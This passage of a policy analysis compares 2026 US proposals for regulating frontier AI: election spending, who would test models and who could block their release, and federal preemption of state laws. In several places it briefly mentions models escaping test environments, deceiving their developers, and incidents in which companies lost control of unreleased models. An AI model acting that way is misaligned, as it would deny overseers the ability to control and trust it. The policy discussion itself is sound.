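| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham, Republican | Leading the Future, with a group that supports data centres | $4,801,981 | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts, Republican | Public First | $274,485 | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Florida, 25th District | Jared Moskowitz, Democrat | Leading the Future | $259,574 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
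| Florida, 25th District | Scott Singer, Republican | Public First | $857,426 | Lost to Moskowitz |
| Montana, 1st District | Aaron Flint, Republican | Leading the Future | $590,428 | Conceded, trailing 45.7% to 51.5% |

Neither network can claim much from these results. It was a good year for Democrats, and most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, so party probably mattered more than AI policy. Florida fits this pattern, since the network that wanted light regulation backed the winning Democrat there and the pro-safety network backed the losing Republican. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) covers more races and reports that the side backed by crypto and AI groups lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. But crypto groups spent about twice as much as AI groups, so that count mostly reflects the crypto groups' failures.

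AI hardly mattered, except perhaps on the issue of data centres. Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline", and Stan reported that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that night. Disliking a data centre is different from wanting federal tests for biological risks, but a politician might respond to both by being tougher on AI companies.

The money could have influenced the Senate talks mainly as a threat. Leading the Future had $31.5 million at the end of June and its network still had $34 million in late October, so senators negotiating in September knew it could spend heavily against them or their colleagues. There is no direct evidence that this changed the draft. The threat looked weaker after the election, when the network had just over $20 million left and few competitive victories. According to Stan, Altman had concluded in October that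 AI money in politics was clearly not working. Gold (2026) found in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were by then also bracing for a Democratic Congress, despite a warm welcome from Trump at the White House.

### Statements by actor

The dates are those of the statement or, where that is unclear, of the report about it.

| Actor | Date | Statement | What it concerned |
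|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed frontier developers | 10 September 2026 | Gave Senate staff feedback on the draft | The Senate talks |
| Google DeepMind (Hassabis) | 14 July 2026 | Proposed an industry-funded testing body under federal oversight | Federal rules in general |
| Google DeepMind (Hassabis) | 12 September 2026 | Called the direction of Amodei's essay correct | Pacing and oversight in general |
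| SpaceXAI (Musk) | 12 September 2026 | Endorsed Amodei's essay | Pacing and oversight in general |
| Meta (Zuckerberg) | 28 July 2026 | Argued for wide access to powerful AI | AI policy in general |
| Google, Meta and Microsoft | 24 July 2026 | Signed Nvidia's letter supporting open weights | Open models |
| Amazon | 2025 | Complained of a patchwork of AI rules | Federal and state rules in general |
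| Nvidia (Huang) | 16 September 2026 | Argued that AI needs no new laws | Regulation in general |
| Nvidia (Huang) | 17 September 2026 | Wanted lawmakers to regulate products | Regulation in general |
| Cohere | 16 September 2026 | Objected as Anthropic called for joint standards | Industry safety standards |
| NetChoice | June 2026 | Opposed audits and data-sharing duties | A House bill |
| National Artificial Intelligence Association | June 2026 | Hoped for a framework with Trump's support | Federal rules in general |
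| TechNet | 2025 | Sought a moratorium on state frontier laws until national standards existed | Federal and state rules in general |
| US Chamber of Commerce | 2025 | Backed the SANDBOX Act | An earlier Cruz bill |
| Andreessen Horowitz | 2025 | Asked Congress to override state limits on model development | Federal and state rules in general |

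## Who would test a model and who could stop its release

Critics of the Senate talks said in September that the negotiators might let AI companies police themselves. Their charge depends on three claims about the Senate draft: that companies could choose whether to have a model tested, that no agency could write binding rules, and that developers and courts would decide which steps were "reasonable". The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

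### Testing, rules and the word "reasonable"

Thune himself told Kight that companies could opt in to testing, which makes the claim about testing the best sourced. Klobuchar evidently wanted more, since she kept insisting that developers work with government experts on testing. Stan thought the fight over the bill was about who runs the safety tests, and Klobuchar, the Democrat in the negotiations, seems to have agreed on this point with Democrats outside them.

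However, the commerce secretary might also have been able to send auditors to a company. If that power was still in the draft in late September, a developer could decline to volunteer a model for testing but could not refuse an inspection. This goes further than self-policing, but perhaps not much further in practice, because an official has to decide to send the auditors and will have little reason to if nobody outside the company knows that a model is dangerous.

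The evidence on binding rules is indirect. It comes from Cantwell's request for rulemaking authority, which Thune told Kight was one of the Democrats' two main sticking points. The draft may still have included some narrower power to set standards.

The claim about "reasonable" steps is the weakest. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a power under which the commerce secretary, rather than the company or a court, would be the first to judge a company's precautions. But with no rule to apply, the secretary might rely on common industry practice, which would let companies influence the standard without formally setting it.

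Every power the bill reportedly gave the government, including the powers to inspect a company and block its model, was optional. Trump had called fears about AI safety a hoax, and Thune told Kight that he understood the president to prefer that companies, rather than Congress or the administration, find ways to secure their systems. If the commerce secretary shared that preference, the government might not use its powers, and companies would be policing themselves even though the statute allowed the government to intervene. This seems to me the best reason for the critics' worry, and it does not depend on the missing details of the text.

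### What the critics wanted instead

Cantwell first raised her concerns on X on 9 September, Gold reported. She was not negotiating the bill, but her view mattered more than an outsider's. Thune told Kight that Klobuchar was trying to sign up more Democratic co-sponsors, including Cantwell and Chris Coons of Delaware, before reintroducing it.

Earlier in 2026, before she favored compulsory standards, Cantwell co-sponsored S. 3952, a bill from Indiana Republican Todd Young that would have written CAISI into law and told it to develop voluntary standards. At a committee hearing on AI and telecommunications, she argued that the federal government had to take the lead in testing frontier models and wanted the national laboratories and experts in cyber, biological and nuclear security involved, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead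 Testing*.

On 7 October, Senator Cantwell published a framework of six principles, which the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) summarises. Under the framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, would write measurable standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The standards would cover cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of human control, automated improvement, and agents that escape their test environments. NIST would update them regularly and write specialised ones for open-source models.

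The framework's most important requirement, as the Senate Commerce Committee described it, is that a developer hold back a covered model until an independent auditor has found that it meets the standards. Thune said the Senate draft would let a developer release a model unless the government intervened.

Government and outside experts would also test models continuously. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a Democratic committee aide said that testing whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon might need national security expertise, while a private tester might be well suited to checking whether agents deceive their operators. This split is sensible because the information needed to judge a weapons test is often secret.

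Cantwell's framework, which is not a bill, also has large gaps. The aide told Roll Call that the enforcement mechanism would "have to come out during discussions", though it could include civil or criminal penalties. Cantwell did not specify who would pick the auditor, what would happen if the auditor and the developer disagreed, or how long an audit could take, so a slow audit could keep a harmless model off the market for months.

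Safety groups made similar demands. Twenty organisations signed the 16 September letter from ARI and its allies, which called for binding government standards and more examination of models before deployment "both internally and externally". Internal deployment matters because a company can use a model on its own systems long before customers see it. The letter does not name the Senate draft, so it is better evidence of what the groups would accept than of what they had read.

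*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August 2026, had already described how such a system should work. The government would set binding standards for each developer's safety framework, drawing on industry practice, its own technical analysis and independent experts. Government examiners would then check compliance. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* adds that officials should have a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for restricting or pausing a model when a developer breaks clear standards or the model poses substantial risks to the public.

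That last demand shows that the safety groups, though they criticized Anthropic's draft bill, also wanted to limit officials' discretion. They disagreed with Anthropic about how much a government would have to prove and who would write the standards.

Hawley, a Republican, was also among the critics. In mid-September, he and Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

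### Thune's worry about executive power

Thune objected that rulemaking authority could give the executive branch too much power. An agency with a broad mandate can keep adding requirements without a new law, and a new president can change them. An administration that disliked a particular developer might also write a rule that mostly hurt that company. The June export controls on Anthropic's models make this risk plausible.

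But the Commerce Department imposed those controls without any new AI rulemaking authority. David Beier, an investor, and Mark MacCarthy, writing for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, described the result as a "secretive, ad hoc licensing system". Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, wanted Congress to replace it with public standards, certified auditors and penalties, and to limit the use of export controls. (Google gives the Brookings Institution unrestricted donations.)

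Even senators had trouble finding out who evaluated models and decided on their release. A letter published in August by Senator Schiff's office (2026) asked the administration which agencies and officials did this and what legal authority they intended to use. It listed CAISI, the National Security Agency, the National Security Council and several other bodies that might have a role.

Binding rules would restrain officials as well as companies. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take comments and give its reasons, and companies can challenge the result in court. Everyone can read the standard before an official applies it. The Senate draft, as Reuters described it, would instead let the commerce secretary ask any covered company at any time whether its steps were reasonable, apparently with no rule defining "reasonable". That could give the executive branch more discretion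 than Cantwell's proposal would.

Thune could reply that the courts would keep the secretary in check under his bill. Cruz told reporters that he wanted a role for "independent judges" in AI safety, according to Roll Call, and he seems to have had something similar in mind. Judges can stop an official who abuses a power, but they can't easily write a technical standard for testing a model's knowledge of virology.

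Congress could also give an agency a narrow power to write rules. The main example was the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in the House on 23 July as H.R. 9925 with five original cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would have 180 days to write rules on three subjects:

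- the minimum contents of a developer's safety framework
- the licensing and oversight of independent verifiers
- which changes to a model or framework are big enough to trigger new duties.

The under secretary could also raise the thresholds that decide which companies the law covers, but could not lower them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office calls this authority "narrow". That is mostly fair, though the bill also allows other rules "reasonably necessary" to run the licensing system.

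However, the largest developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the under secretary licensed the first one able to take on a client. If the licensing rules took the full 180 days and the first licence followed immediately, the requirement could begin about 18 months after the bill became law, and models could change a great deal in that time.

### A finished model that might help make a weapon

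To compare the proposals, suppose that each has become law and its testing bodies are operating. A large developer has finished a model and plans to release it in three weeks. The developer's own tests suggest that the model could give someone with some laboratory training useful help in making a dangerous virus, but its scientists disagree about how much that help matters.

Under the Senate draft, a developer that has tested its own model would not have to invite anyone else to test it. The developer would have a duty of care and would have to report serious risks and a plan to address them. Nobody has reported who would receive this information or when it would be due. If developers had a month to report, a model could be on sale before the government knew about the tests.

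If the commerce secretary found out in time, the secretary could demand proof of reasonable steps and perhaps send auditors. The government might then block the release, but the sources disagree on whether it would need a judge's order first. They also did not define an unsafe model or give a standard of proof or a deadline for a decision.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would test the model before release and recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and its response, and could then release the model even if CAISI thought it dangerous. The developer could also release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. OpenAI's proposed notice to organisations whose systems a model has broken into would not apply, because this model has not broken into any.

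Much depends on whether CAISI could do the work in time, since a compulsory test is of little use until somebody has built a reliable one. Khan made the general point in a markup for the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), arguing that the blueprint's obligations form a sequence with unstated prerequisites.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, an independent evaluator, possibly paid by the developer, would assess the company periodically. If one of these assessments found an imminent risk, the evaluator would have 72 hours after finishing it to tell the Commerce Department. The department could then petition a federal judge, who would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, as Hashim reported. The published accounts give no deadline for the judge. The scientists' disagreement would probably help the developer, since the department would have to prove that a catastrophe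 was imminent.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act has the fastest procedure for stopping a model, but the government might not hear about a problem soon enough to use it. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but a worrying result in a laboratory test doesn't count as one. The bill defines the term as stolen or altered weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk.

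The developer would have to publish its risk assessments no later than the model's release, so the government might first see the test results on launch day. The developer could redact details that might endanger the public, but would have to send the under secretary a complete copy. It would also send a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier and give it access to their records and systems on request. The verifier would report at least every six months, and within seven days if new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

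The secretary could then act as follows:

1. On a preliminary determination, the secretary issues a provisional order that takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
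3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at the latest. To keep the model off the market, the secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order before then.
4. The final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it on a new finding.
5. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

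The word "imminent" is less of an obstacle in the July text than in Anthropic's draft, because the July text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A secretary could plausibly argue that the risk is present once the model is ready for release, even if an attack would take a year to prepare. The secretary would still have to show that the model's help is not publicly available and that the risk is foreseeable and material.

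This procedure also gives Thune's worry some support. Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. A secretary could therefore block a model for up to 45 days and let the order expire without a judge ever reviewing whether the evidence was good enough. The bill limits this risk by forbidding a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different. It would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

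The verifier would usually judge whether the developer had reduced risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. That principle is reasonable, but people can disagree enormously about how large the benefits and risks are. A very useful model might pass despite a small chance that it would help cause a pandemic.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025. Solender describes it as establishing a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems. The bill would place the program in the Energy Department, which runs most of the national laboratories, and bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

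Government scientists could test whether the model could help with weapons, and the developer could not refuse. But the ban depends on whether the developer takes part in the testing, so the bill would not clearly stop a developer that cooperated fully from releasing a model that did badly in the tests.

Under Cantwell's framework, a model's dangerous abilities would trigger closer review, probably by government specialists, and the developer could not release the model until an independent audit confirmed that it met NIST's standards. She left open who would enforce this.

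| Proposal | Who tests | Who could stop the release | On what grounds | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | The developer, and perhaps government auditors | The government, possibly only through a court | The model is unsafe; no definition reported | No deadline reported |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Nobody | None | The developer can go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline |
| Anthropic's draft | A registered evaluator | A federal judge | Imminent risk above a threshold | No deadline reported for the judge |
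| FRONTIER Act, July text | The developer, and a licensed verifier for the largest companies | The commerce secretary | A present or impending catastrophic risk | As soon as the developer receives the order |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department | The ban applies automatically | The developer did not take part | Before release |
| Cantwell's framework | Government and independent testers | Not settled | No audit confirming that the model meets the standards | Before release |

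Most of these proposals let the developer release the model if everyone else is slow, underfunded or undecided, but under Cantwell's framework delay prevents release. That difference would probably matter more in this case than who tests the model, because the evidence is ambiguous and three weeks is not long to resolve it.

By early December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) called the new version the least prescriptive of three serious bills on frontier AI, although it kept a regulator in the Commerce Department and a power to block dangerous models. Schiff's MONITOR Act was the strictest on releases because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

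### How voluntary testing has worked

Whether opt-in testing would be enough depends partly on how companies have behaved without a law. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the Biden administration, which included testing models before release. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

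These scores are based on what companies disclosed, so a company that protected its weights well but did not say so would get no credit. The study therefore probably understates how much companies did. It is better evidence of a weakness in the voluntary system, that outsiders could not check the promises, than of the companies' conduct.

The summer edition of the *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) found that only three of the seven developers it assessed, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. The institute campaigns for regulation and later signed the letter to the Senate, but readers can check this finding fairly easily against the companies' publications.

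In September 2026, Rozen named the same three companies as having the most advanced American models. The companies closest to the frontier were therefore already testing, which supporters of opt-in testing could see as good news. But the gap between them and the next group had narrowed by 2026, and an opt-in law would have the least effect on companies that had chosen not to test.

A promise to let outsiders examine a model before public release would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which happened during an internal test. OpenAI did disclose the breach, which counts in favour of voluntary action. ARI and its allies nevertheless accused AI companies of not being fully transparent about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. The public record can't show how many such incidents went unreported.

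In September, Amodei and Altman promised outside evaluators more access. Such promises can quickly bring about changes that a law might take years to require, but a company can withdraw them. By December, the administration seems to have wanted something firmer. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until the end of that month to hire external safety auditors.

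This record best supports the critics' case for making some testing compulsory, because voluntary testing has been uneven and hard to verify. It provides much less evidence on whether a government agency would test models better, or whether officials should be able to block their release.

### What would settle the argument

Some of the dispute is about facts that Congress or the companies could establish:

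- **The text of the draft.** The definition of "reasonable", any penalties and the conditions for sending auditors would show how much the bill left to companies. If auditors could enter before a release and the secretary had to publish standards, most of the self-policing charge would fail.
- **What outside testers find.** Developers could give government and independent testers the same models that their own staff had already tested, and publish how often the outsiders found serious dangers that the staff had missed. If this almost never happened, the case for compulsory outside testing would be much weaker.
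- **What companies do with bad results.** A record of every serious warning before a release, and of whether the company delayed, changed or released the model, would show whether advice is enough. OpenAI's design depends on companies taking CAISI's advice.
- **How long a good test takes.** If testers need two weeks to assess biological risks, an audit before release would cost developers little. If they need six months, Cantwell's framework could hold back many safe models.
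- **The evidence behind the June export controls.** If the government had strong evidence of danger, the episode would support giving it a fast power to act. If it had little, Thune and Anthropic would have a better case for putting a judge in the way.

Even with complete answers, people would still disagree about which mistake is worse. If a government can act quickly on uncertain evidence, it will sometimes block a safe model, and may do so for political reasons. Requiring it to prove its case first means it will sometimes act too late to prevent harm that a court can't reverse, such as a biological attack.

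## Whether federal rules should override state AI laws

State laws already impose several of the duties the senators were discussing. A federal law that only added duties would give frontier developers one more set of rules to follow. They would have a single set only if Congress also overrode the state laws. The industry's interest in a federal bill therefore depends largely on preemption.

Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that the technology industry praised a March 2026 White House plan because it asked Congress to override state laws on developers' liability and did not create a new rulemaking agency. OpenAI and Anthropic had other reasons to want a federal law, such as binding their competitors, but much of the industry mainly wanted relief from state laws.

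Preemption also loses a bill votes. In *Congress needs an AI framework now*, Knapp (2026) called it a losing issue with voters and warned that it could block federal rules that most lawmakers would otherwise accept. More than 250 state lawmakers had recently opposed an override. Knapp works for the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group that opposes preemption, but Congress's record in 2025 supports his warning.

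### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar laws. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's comparison, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They also define catastrophic risk almost identically, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or other serious crime that the model commits without supervision, or a model that evades control.

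The Illinois version requires a large developer to:

- publish a safety framework that explains how it sets risk thresholds, reviews models before release, protects model weights and responds to incidents
- file a transparency report before it releases a new or modified frontier model
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury
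- hire an independent auditor every year.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the law gives injured people no new right to sue. It also sets no limit on how much risk a model may pose. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that even the audits check whether a company has followed its own standards.

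The main differences among the three laws are these:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main provisions start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits in January 2028 |
| Independent audits | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes, with more duties for companies |
| Bars local AI rules | Yes | Silent | Yes |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more California acts, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026, according to CIO Dive (The Next Web put the signing a day earlier). SB 813 creates a system of independent verification organisations that assess AI models. A state agency will set requirements for their expertise, methods and independence. The system is voluntary for companies, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

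AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and only firms on it will be able to sell the audits the act covers. The two acts mainly regulate the people who check AI companies. This could still matter a great deal, because Khan found that hardly anyone is currently qualified to audit a frontier developer. LaCasse noted that neither act contains the "kill switch" requirement of SB 1047, a broader California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

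### The attempts to override the states

In 2025, Republicans tried to block enforcement of state AI laws without creating federal safety rules to replace them. They attached a moratorium to a large budget bill and tied it to broadband money. Obsolete reported that states would lose access to $500 million in new funding if they refused. The moratorium threatened 20 existing laws and 30 proposals in California alone, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025).

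Andrews described the plan's collapse in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. Cruz, who had proposed the moratorium, agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to shorten it to five years and exempt laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses. Blackburn abandoned the deal in less than a day, then joined Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 on 1 July.

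The vote makes opposition to preemption look broader than it was. Cruz voted to remove his own proposal after the compromise failed, but he still supported preemption. The episode does show that a blanket ban on state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them, could not get through the Senate. It also put the two leaders of the Commerce Committee on opposite sides more than a year before the Senate talks, which probably made Cantwell warier of any override that Cruz negotiated.

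By November 2025, House Republican leaders were considering adding an override of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, by the Center for American Progress, a think tank. The Daily Signal, citing Axios, reported that Cruz and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, circulated possible wording. Trump supported the effort, but it failed in early December because other Republicans objected. Scalise said supporters were "looking at other places" to pass it (Belanger, 2025, *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*).

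In April 2026, Musk's company X.AI sued to block Colorado's AI Act, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. According to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026), Colorado's attorney general agreed that same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked the law three days later. The administration could thus weaken state laws without Congress, but only one at a time.

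### The Obernolte-Trahan draft of June 2026

On 4 June, Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft and the forerunner of their FRONTIER Act. Unlike the 2025 proposals, it offered substantial federal rules in exchange for overriding state laws. Large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks and could face fines of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

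The proposal would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still regulate how people use or deploy models. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal version. Roll Call pointed out that the text does not distinguish federalizing these laws from preempting them. The override would also cover a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarks.

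The federal version would differ from the state laws in its definition of a critical safety incident and the structure of its penalties, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought its override made it worse than nothing as written. His main worry was the phrase "specifically regulating", which appears in no existing preemption law, so nobody can be confident how a court would read it. If a state required developers to train chatbots not to encourage self-harm in children, for example, it could call this a rule about a product that children use. A developer could answer that the rule governs model training, which the draft counts as development.

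Some commentators thought the override would apply only to the three frontier laws and similar future laws. Bullock wrote that if the sponsors could make this clear, most AI safety advocates would probably support the bill or stop opposing it. Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026) reports that Trahan was willing to revise the text.

Meanwhile, the White House and some members of Congress were working on a separate package that combined an override of state AI laws with measures such as children's online safety rules. According to Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026), this suggested that the Obernolte-Trahan draft was not the likely vehicle for AI policy in that Congress. Blackburn's spokesperson said the package was not a "blanket pre-emption" of all AI or child safety laws.

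### What each side wanted

OpenAI wanted states to pass AI laws first and Congress to replace those laws later, an approach called reverse federalism. Lehane argued in July that differing state laws are hard for regulators to enforce, confuse consumers and take money that developers could spend on safety. But he wanted states to stay active on issues such as youth protection and electricity.

Anthropic wanted to keep state laws until Congress passed a rigorous federal one, though its October draft bill would have overridden them without meeting that condition. OpenAI's blueprint also called for a federal framework before state laws were overridden, so on paper the two companies differed in June mainly on how rigorous the federal law would have to be.

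The trade group TechNet supported the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, arguing that a pause would help Congress write federal rules. Reason Foundation's *Next steps after the Senate rejected an AI regulation moratorium* objected that laws like SB 1047 regulate the underlying technology instead of particular misuses of it. Unlike the usual complaint about differing state rules, this objection would apply even if every state passed the same law on frontier models.

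Safety groups feared losing state laws that already worked. Brad Carson, who heads ARI, said the June draft would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling, meaning states could no longer set stricter rules than the federal ones. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI left much more room for overriding state laws than Carson did, saying a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

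### Whether the state laws conflict

The case for preemption from conflicting obligations runs roughly as follows:

1. A developer releases the same model in every state, so it has to follow every state's law.
2. The states' laws differ.
3. Because they differ, following all of them is impossible or very expensive.
4. The expense slows useful AI or takes resources from safety.
5. Only a federal override can remove the differences.

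Few people dispute that developers sell nationally. Obernolte and Trahan wrote in an op-ed that the most advanced systems "are built in one state and used in all 50", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). State laws also differ, but the claim that these differences are a serious burden is harder to support.

Two laws conflict when a company cannot obey one without breaking the other. This would happen if one state required it to publish a test result that another required it to keep secret. In their comparisons, the law firms do not identify any such conflict among the three frontier laws. If one state requires an incident report within 72 hours and another allows two weeks, the developer can comply with both by reporting to each within 72 hours. Hiring an auditor to comply with Illinois law does not violate New York law.

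Lawyers disagree about how to describe the result. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues wrote in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the Illinois act adds to an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) found the three laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from the audits, and Davis Wright Tremaine thought they had effectively become a national standard. Law firms sell advice on complying with different rules, so they have little reason to play down the differences. That makes the view that the laws are similar more convincing, at least for frontier safety. "Patchwork" may fairly describe state AI law as a whole.

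The remaining problem is duplication, because a developer has to deal with three sets of officials who may interpret the same words differently. The added expense is probably small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Lehane's concern about startups carries little weight here, because the heavier duties do not apply to companies below that threshold.

A strong enough federal law could end much of the duplication without preemption, so the claim that only an override can help is also doubtful. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, all three state laws let a developer comply by meeting a designated federal standard that is substantially equivalent. Illinois also requires that the federal standard include audits at least as rigorous as its own. However, companies would still depend on somebody designating the federal standard, and states could still pass new kinds of rules.

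The better argument for an override is that states may add new rules. Lehane warned of "policy creep", since legislatures often add provisions to win votes. For example, an auditor that Illinois considers competent might not be on California's auditor register, so a developer could need two auditors for similar work. Knapp replied that worries about a hypothetical patchwork should not delay action today. Congress could also wait to override the states until a real conflict appears, but a company may not want to rely on that after watching Congress fail to pass an AI law for years.

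Bullock also argued for federal rules on the grounds that states lack the expertise and authority to run a complicated technical programme, whether or not their laws conflict. He wrote that xAI had complied with California's law by publishing a framework with only general descriptions of its practices, and that California had no realistic way to demand more. Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but gives no agency explicit power to define it. A federal agency with rulemaking authority could do better in both cases. This is a good reason to pass a federal law but not to override the states, because Congress could set minimum standards and leave state laws in place.

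### The sequencing objection and the Senate draft

Khan objected that Congress can override state laws on the day a bill takes effect, but building the federal system that replaces them may take years. As a precedent, she cited a 2022 law requiring companies to report serious cyber incidents. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of which incidents counted.

She was writing about OpenAI's blueprint, and her objection applies less well to the Senate draft. A duty of care can start at once because it does not depend on a new test or a licensed auditor. The commerce secretary could also demand proof of reasonable steps on the first day. As far as anyone reported, the draft's main duties did not have to wait for a long rulemaking, but developers would not know at first what "reasonable" meant.

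Some state requirements had no reported federal counterpart, so the public might have lost them for good, not just for a few years.

| State requirement | Nearest reported term in the Senate draft |
|---|---|
| Published safety framework | None reported |
| Transparency report before release | Reports of serious risks; nobody said whether the public would see them |
| Incident reports, within 72 hours in Illinois | None reported |
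| Yearly independent audit, in Illinois | The commerce secretary might send government auditors |
| Whistleblower protection, in California and Illinois | None reported |
| Fines | None reported |

In return, the public would have gained the duty of care and a federal power to block an unsafe model. Those could be worth more than published documents if officials used them. Otherwise the exchange looks poor, because the main duties in the state laws apply whether or not an official decides to act.

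The actual text may have contained more than the sources described. The override may also have been narrower than the table implies, since the aides limited it to certain risks and a whistleblower law might have survived. Only California's frontier law was in force in September 2026, so an override passed that month would have ended that law and stopped two others from taking effect. The immediate loss would therefore have been smaller than the phrase "losing state laws" suggests, but Illinois's audits, the most demanding of the state requirements, might never have happened.

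### Wording that both sides might accept

The most promising compromise is what Bullock calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress would override state rules on transparency, incident reporting and audits only where it created federal rules on the same subjects. To answer Khan's objection as well, each part of the override would have to wait until its federal replacement was in operation. The clause might bar a state from enforcing a frontier safety requirement against a developer once a federal requirement on the same subject, at least as strict, applies to that developer and is in operation.

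Under this wording, California could keep enforcing its rule on safety frameworks until developers had to publish frameworks under federal law. Illinois could keep its audits until licensed federal auditors had begun work. If Congress never created a whistleblower rule, the state rules would survive. The bill could list the affected state provisions by name, which would avoid years of litigation over a phrase like "specifically regulating". Like the June draft as Rep. Jay Obernolte's office described it, the bill could also let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules and opt to receive the auditors' reports.

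Developers would eventually get one set of rules. OpenAI could hardly object to the delay, since its own blueprint put the federal framework first. Rigorous federal duties would meet Anthropic's June condition. Steinhauser's test would also be met, because each federal rule would have to be at least as protective as the state rule it replaced.

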